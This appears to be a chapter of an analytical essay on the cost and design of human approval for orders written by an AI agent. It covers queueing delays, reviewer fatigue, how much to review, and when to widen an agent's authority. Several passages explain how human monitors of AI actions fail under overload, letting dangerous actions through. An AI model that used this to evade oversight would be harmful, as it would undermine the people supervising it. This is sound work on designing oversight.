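Cost is one reason to let software take over routine review. Suppose an automated check costs €0.02 per order, finds only half of all wrong orders, and delays 0.4% of correct ones at a cost of €100 each. The delays add about €0.40 per order, twenty times the price of the check. If catching a wrong order saves €2,200 on average, the check breaks even when about one order in 2,600 is wrong. A purchaser who costs €15 per order and finds 80% of wrong orders breaks even when about one in 120 is wrong.

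Fatigue also doesn't affect software. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode's detection rate stayed flat throughout a session, unlike the testers'. The information a reviewer needs is also often available before a failure. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. In 72% of the runs, they found evidence against the error that was available before the failure. No agent acted on it in 88% of the runs with such evidence. Wang and colleagues conclude that independent judges who read this evidence could have caught most of the errors, but they did not test such judges, and they used an AI model to classify the runs.

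However, an automated check covers only what its designers put into it. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) note in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of agents that run computer networks, that even a sound check does not protect against outdated evidence or faults in the check itself. Such a fault recurs every time the check runs, so a program that ignores units will pass every order that wrongly gives the quantity in boxes.

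The measured detection rates come from shell commands and airline bookings, so they are weak evidence of how often these reviewers would catch wrong purchase orders. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it said that switching to it was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. In August 2026 the company made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers, after finding that it matched or outperformed manual review on every measure tested, but the comparison was with typical users rather than careful ones.

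Software seems to me the better reviewer for ordinary repeat orders, as long as it checks them against the plan and the supplier's data. Purchasers would then review the orders it blocks, along with first purchases and very expensive ones. But before a company stops having purchasers review repeat orders, it should measure what they add by sending the same planted errors to them and to the software. If the software stops 85 of 100 wrong orders, the purchasers stop 40, and 12 get past both, then removing the purchasers would let three more through.

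In 10,000 real orders with an error rate of 1%, the purchasers would therefore prevent three more mistakes, and their time would cost €150,000. Their review pays only if such a mistake costs more than €50,000 on average. This threshold is above the €44,000 charge for cancelling the seals but below the €132,000 loss after delivery. The estimate of three in 100 is also rough. The true number could be from about one to nine, so the company would need to plant more errors before it stopped reviewing its expensive orders.

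## The cost of waiting for approval

The €15 for a check covers only the purchaser's time, but an order may wait hours or days before the purchaser opens it. APQC's *Cycle time in days to issue a purchase order*, a benchmark of 1,250 companies, gives a median of two days, including weekends, from receiving a purchase requisition to sending the order. Those two days include other work, such as asking suppliers for quotes, but a 15-minute check can account for very little of that time.

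Waiting is often free at first. The pump maker has to order its June seals by 4 May, so if the planning run proposes the order on 27 April, the purchaser can take a week over it at no cost. After that the costs start, and some come in jumps:

- Each day after 4 May delays the pumps by a day, at €1,000. If the supplier fixes its production schedule every Monday at noon, an approval at one o'clock costs a week, or €7,000.
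- A quote can expire. If the motor supplier holds its price of €200 for 14 days and then asks €210, a late approval adds €3,000 to an order for 300 motors.
- The plan can change. If a customer cancels 50 pumps while the seal order is waiting, and the purchaser then approves the original 500 seals, the company buys 100 too many, for €4,000.

Planning software lets companies allow for some of the wait. SAP's software has a purchasing processing time, which SAP's *Exploring Scheduling* describes as the working days a buyer has to turn a requisition into an order. SAP (2022) says it covers approvals and communication with the supplier. Microsoft's *Safety margins* describes a similar "reorder margin" in Dynamics 365. The allowance prevents late orders, but the company has to decide earlier, using an older forecast. A company that keeps safety stock also needs more of it. If demand varies independently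 from week to week, safety stock grows with the square root of the lead time, so adding a week of approval to a four-week delivery increases it by about 12%.

A wrong setting can use up the time allowed for approval before anyone sees the order. In an example from SAP's *p2p delivery times for purchase orders or whats a week* (2022), a company enters a six-week delivery time as 30 days instead of 42. Its requisitions then appear 12 days late, and a faster approval can't make up the lost time.

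Slow approvals may also tempt people to bypass them. Amazon Business, which sells to companies, cites an APQC finding about "maverick" purchases, which are made outside agreed contracts. Companies where these made up at least 2% of purchasing took a median of 16 hours longer to issue an order than companies where they made up less than 1%. The slow process may have caused the maverick purchases, or a disorganised purchasing department may have caused both.

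### How a queue forms

Suppose one reviewer handles an average of 12 requests an hour, and λ requests arrive in an average hour. The average time from a request's arrival to the decision, in hours, is:

1 ÷ (12 − λ)

| Requests per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 10 minutes |
| 9 | 75% | 20 minutes |
| 10 | 83% | 30 minutes |
| 11 | 92% | 60 minutes |
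| 11.5 | 96% | 2 hours |

Each figure includes five minutes for the review itself. At 12 requests an hour, the queue grows without limit because the reviewer can never make up the time spent idle when no requests are waiting. A purchaser who needs 15 minutes per order can handle four an hour. If that purchaser were busy for the same share of the time, each order would take three times as long, including the wait.

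The formula assumes that requests arrive at random and independently of each other, that review times follow an exponential distribution (so they vary widely around their average), and that the reviewer is always at work and takes requests in order. It also assumes that nobody withdraws a request and that these conditions last long enough for the queue to settle.

Review times matter a great deal. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula for the wait before a review starts:

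ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) × (1 + c²) ÷ 2 × average review time

Here ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy, and c² is the variance of the review times divided by the square of their average. If every review takes exactly five minutes, c² is 0, and the average time to a decision at 11 requests an hour falls from 60 minutes to about 33. If 19 reviews in 20 take two minutes and the twentieth takes 62, because the reviewer has to call a supplier, the average review still takes five minutes, but the average time to a decision rises to 3 hours 40 minutes. A company could shorten the queue considerably by passing those calls to a colleague.

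An agent can save work on average and still lengthen the queue if its mistakes are rare but take a long time to repair. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, a task takes an hour by hand and an average of 0.85 hours with AI, including the repair of mistakes that slipped through. When fewer than about 0.76 tasks arrive per hour, they wait longer with AI than without it.

Expired approvals add to the reviewer's load because those requests must be reviewed again. If ten new requests arrive per hour and one approval in ten expires before the order goes out, the reviewer gets 11.1 requests an hour, and each takes about 68 minutes instead of 30, including the wait.

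### Who should join the queue

When the reviewer is busy, most of the waiting that a new request adds is for other requests. If requests arrive at 11 an hour, one more adds 12 hours of waiting in total, 11 of them for other requests. At six an hour, it adds 20 minutes in total. If an hour of waiting costs an assumed €2.50 on average, the added delay costs €30 at 11 requests an hour and about €0.80 at six.

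The break-even rule should therefore count this delay as part of the cost of a check. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, prove a version of this for a system that can let an AI decision through or send it to a person. As the backlog grows, the risk threshold for review should rise. When the AI becomes less reliable, the system should send more decisions for review, provided that the added risk outweighs the added congestion. If people must review more decisions than they can handle, no threshold helps, and the company needs more reviewers or fewer requests.

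Reviewers may raise the risk threshold for checking a draft without being told to. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer who weighs the cost of delay checks less when the queue is long, even when not tired. In one example, risky drafts became more common, and the threshold rose from about 11% to 33%. It is better for the company to set this threshold itself, since a purchaser on a busy Friday may not know which orders would cost €132,000 to get wrong.

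*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) instead proposes that institutions reviewing large numbers of submissions limit what enters the queue. Each submitter gets an allowance per period, and submissions above it carry an extra cost. The pump maker could give each agent 20 review requests a day and charge the department that runs the agent for any more. The exception route needs enough capacity of its own, or a second queue will form there.

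Sharing one queue among reviewers also reduces delays. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) treats review as one queue served by several experts. With two reviewers and 22 requests an hour, each request takes about 31 minutes on average in a shared queue, compared with 60 minutes if each reviewer has a separate queue receiving 11 requests an hour.

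Absent reviewers may cause more delay than busy ones. *Why am I Waiting?* (2022) analyzed the causes of waiting time in the records of one manufacturing process with 225 cases. It attributed 57% of the waiting time to people or machines being outside their working hours, 22% to batching, and only 4% to waiting behind earlier work. The 57% may be too high, because the method sometimes misclassified other delays as absence in tests on artificial data, and results from a factory may not apply to a purchasing department. But if a request arrives at five on a Friday afternoon and the purchaser returns at nine on Monday, it waits 64 hours even if the queue is short.

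### A reviewer who tires

The queue formula treats the hundredth review of the day as equal to the first. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled what happens if it isn't. The test used 125 actions by coding agents, of which Turan had labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. Software gave each action a risk score and sent those above a threshold to a reviewer. The reviewer was simulated, and the probability of a correct decision after ℓ reviews was:

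max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the number of reviews before fatigue sets in. With C = 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, but is right half the time by the 50th and 20% of the time from the 65th on.

| Reviews before fatigue (C) | Best share to review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through when reviewing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
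| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At first, sending a larger share of actions to the reviewer reduces the number of dangerous ones that nobody checks. Beyond the best share, the extra requests tire the reviewer so much that more dangerous actions get through overall.

The curve follows from the assumed fatigue, as Turan acknowledges, so it is not evidence about how people behave. Anthropic also observed a decline in its testers, but nobody has fitted the formula to real reviewers. The simulated reviewer never takes a break or recovers, and it makes no mistakes when fresh, whereas real purchasers make some even then.

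The review rates of 64% and 72% also shouldn't become targets for purchasing. Two thirds of Turan's actions were labeled dangerous, so a low review rate would have let many of them through. If one order in 100 is wrong and a trigger finds most of the wrong ones, the best share to review is probably much lower.

### Limits from control rooms

Control-room operators have faced a similar problem for decades, and their industry has set limits on how many alarms they should get. The main documents are the American standard ISA-18.2, its international counterpart IEC 62682, and EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of equipment users. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) summarises their targets. In normal operation, an operator should get about one alarm every ten minutes. About two is "sub-optimal", and more than two is poor. During an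 upset, the target is no more than ten alarms in any ten minutes.

The stated reason for the normal rate is that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess an alarm, act and see the plant respond. Chemical Engineering, a trade magazine, reports 12 an hour as the most that the three documents consider manageable over the long term. (The IChemE Safety Centre used the third edition of EEMUA 191; EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024) is the fourth.)

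These limits come largely from practical experience, and experiments suggest that they are cautious. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* describes tests in which refinery operators and pipeline controllers responded to simulated alarms for an hour. They took 19 to 26 seconds per alarm, and a backlog formed only at 30 alarms per ten minutes. At that rate, they kept up with important alarms by spending less time on minor ones. But the operators had no other work to do during the tests, and these results concern speed, not whether each response was right.

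A purchasing department can more safely adopt the idea of limiting approval requests per person than the specific limits used for alarms. If each review takes five minutes, the alarm target of six an hour keeps a reviewer busy half the time, and the maximum of 12 fills the whole hour, so the queue keeps growing. If each review takes 15 minutes, two an hour fill half the time. Alarms also usually point to a real problem, whereas most approval requests are for correct orders, so reviewers may lose concentration sooner than people monitoring alarms.

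### Grouping and holding orders

A purchaser who reviews the 40 orders for the June pumps together reads the pump schedule only once, and can notice that two of the orders duplicate each other. But the first order in the group has to wait for the last. If orders arrive evenly through the week and the purchaser reviews them on Friday afternoon, they wait half a week on average. One wrong line is also easy to miss among 40, as with Zalando's batches of thousands of prices. Closing each group early enough for its most urgent order and listing the unusual lines first both help.

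Another option is to hold an order in an outbox for a set time and send it unless somebody cancels it, so nobody has to click to approve a correct order. If the agent writes the order for 500 boxes on 27 April and the software holds it until 30 April, the purchaser has three days to cancel it for free, and the seals still arrive on time.

The hold protects the company only if someone checks the outbox, so it has the same weakness as a notice sent after the fact. A 24-hour hold that starts on Friday evening ends before anyone is back at work, so the software should count working hours. A hold is also unsuitable for urgent orders.

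### A small first release

The company can also send a tenth of a large order first and the rest after the supplier confirms, much as scheduling agreements already divide a purchase into separate deliveries. A tenth of 500 boxes is 50 boxes, or 600 seals. If the agent orders these on 27 April, the supplier's confirmation two days later lists 600 seals for €24,000, while a tenth of the plan would be 50 seals for €2,000. Software can compare the two and stop the order for the remaining 450 boxes. The company then has 100 surplus seals worth €4,000, instead of a surplus worth €220,000.

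Staging can also cause a shortage. Suppose the order of 42 boxes is correct and the first release is four boxes. If the rest never goes out, the pump maker has 148 seals, enough for 74 of its 300 pumps. Someone has to be responsible for sending the second release by 4 May. The supplier may also charge for two deliveries or withdraw a quantity discount. If the software sends the rest without checking the order first, staging only postpones any mistake. Spending limits should count both releases as one order.

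### When nobody answers

Every approval needs a rule for silence. If the software never sends an unanswered order, a purchaser's holiday can stop the factory. If it always sends one, the approval is only a delay. How long it makes sense to wait depends on what the review is worth and on D, the cost of a day's delay:

longest worthwhile wait = p × d × L ÷ D

This is 0.35 days, or about eight hours, for a seal order with no time to spare, a 1% chance of error, an 80% detection rate and €44,000 at stake. It rises to three and a half days if the agent has changed the unit and the chance of error is 10%.

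Ordering the quantity a planner has already approved may be a better default than either sending or blocking the agent's order. If a planner has approved 500 seals for June, the software can order 500 single seals and leave the agent's change for later. This fails if the supplier really has stopped selling single seals, but the supplier will then query or reject the order.

If the approver doesn't respond, an order should first go to a deputy. *Who's Watching the AI Agents Watching Your Supply Chain?* (Nance, 2026), an article from the software vendor SPS Commerce, advises companies to name an owner for every out-of-hours alert and decide who takes over if that person doesn't respond. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), written for the Australian government, suggests tracking how long requests have been waiting. When reviewers have too many requests,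 a company can slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

If the system sends orders by default when reviewers don't respond, reviewers may learn that they can ignore requests. A company should count how many orders go out this way, and exclude new suppliers and very expensive orders from the rule.

### Widening an agent's authority

Operators can let an agent with a good record act without approval. Nance describes four levels that Gartner uses for agents: observe, advise, act with approval, and act autonomously. Turan recommends delegating authority by category, with the operator's consent, and letting the operator revoke it.

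It takes a long record of orders without mistakes to show that errors are rare. After 300 such orders, the company can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. To establish a rate below 0.1%, it needs about 3,000. This assumes that reviewers would have noticed every mistake. If they notice only 40%, then after 300 orders with no mistakes found, the company can only be confident that the error rate is below about 2.5%.

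The record also covers only past conditions. If the agent's model or instructions change, or a supplier changes its packaging, the agent's authority should shrink automatically until a new sample of reviewed orders supports restoring it. A clean record on €1,000 orders does not justify a limit of €50,000, because the larger orders may involve different suppliers and contracts.

### Reviewing everything, nothing or a share

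Suppose the pump maker's agent writes 1,000 orders at an average of 3.5 an hour. Ten of them are wrong, and each wrong order causes an average avoidable loss of €2,200. One purchaser reviews four orders an hour, at €15 per order. One order in 50 has no time to spare, and delaying it costs €1,000 per eight-hour working day. Averaged across all orders, each hour of delay costs €2.50 per order.

A trigger flags a fifth of the orders, including nine of the ten wrong ones. The purchaser catches 80% of mistakes when reviewing five or six orders a day, but only 60% when reviewing 28. All these figures are invented and exclude correct orders that the purchaser makes worse.

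| Orders reviewed | Mistakes stopped | Loss from the other mistakes | Labour | Delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | €22,000 | €0 | €0 | €22,000 |
| A random fifth | 1.6 | €18,480 | €3,000 | €150 | €21,630 |
| The flagged fifth | 7.2 | €6,160 | €3,000 | €150 | €9,310 |
| All | 6.0 | €8,800 | €15,000 | €5,000 | €28,800 |

Reviewing every order costs more than reviewing none. The average order takes two hours to get through the queue under full review, compared with 18 minutes when the purchaser reviews only a fifth of orders. Reviewing a random fifth saves almost nothing, so nearly all of the benefit of reviewing the flagged fifth comes from the trigger that selects them. If one order in ten had no time to spare, instead of one in 50, the delay from full review would cost €25,000, and the delay from reviewing only the flagged fifth would cost about €760.

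If two purchasers shared one queue and each caught 80% of mistakes, delay under full review would cost about €770 and the total would be about €20,200. That is slightly less than with no review, but still more than twice the total for reviewing only the flagged fifth. Full review would stop 0.8 more mistakes than review of the flagged fifth, for about €12,600 more in labour and delay, so it would be cheaper only if the average mistake cost more than about €15,800. A mistake on an order like the one for seals costs €44,000 to undo, so the pump maker should review all such orders and use the trigger for the rest.
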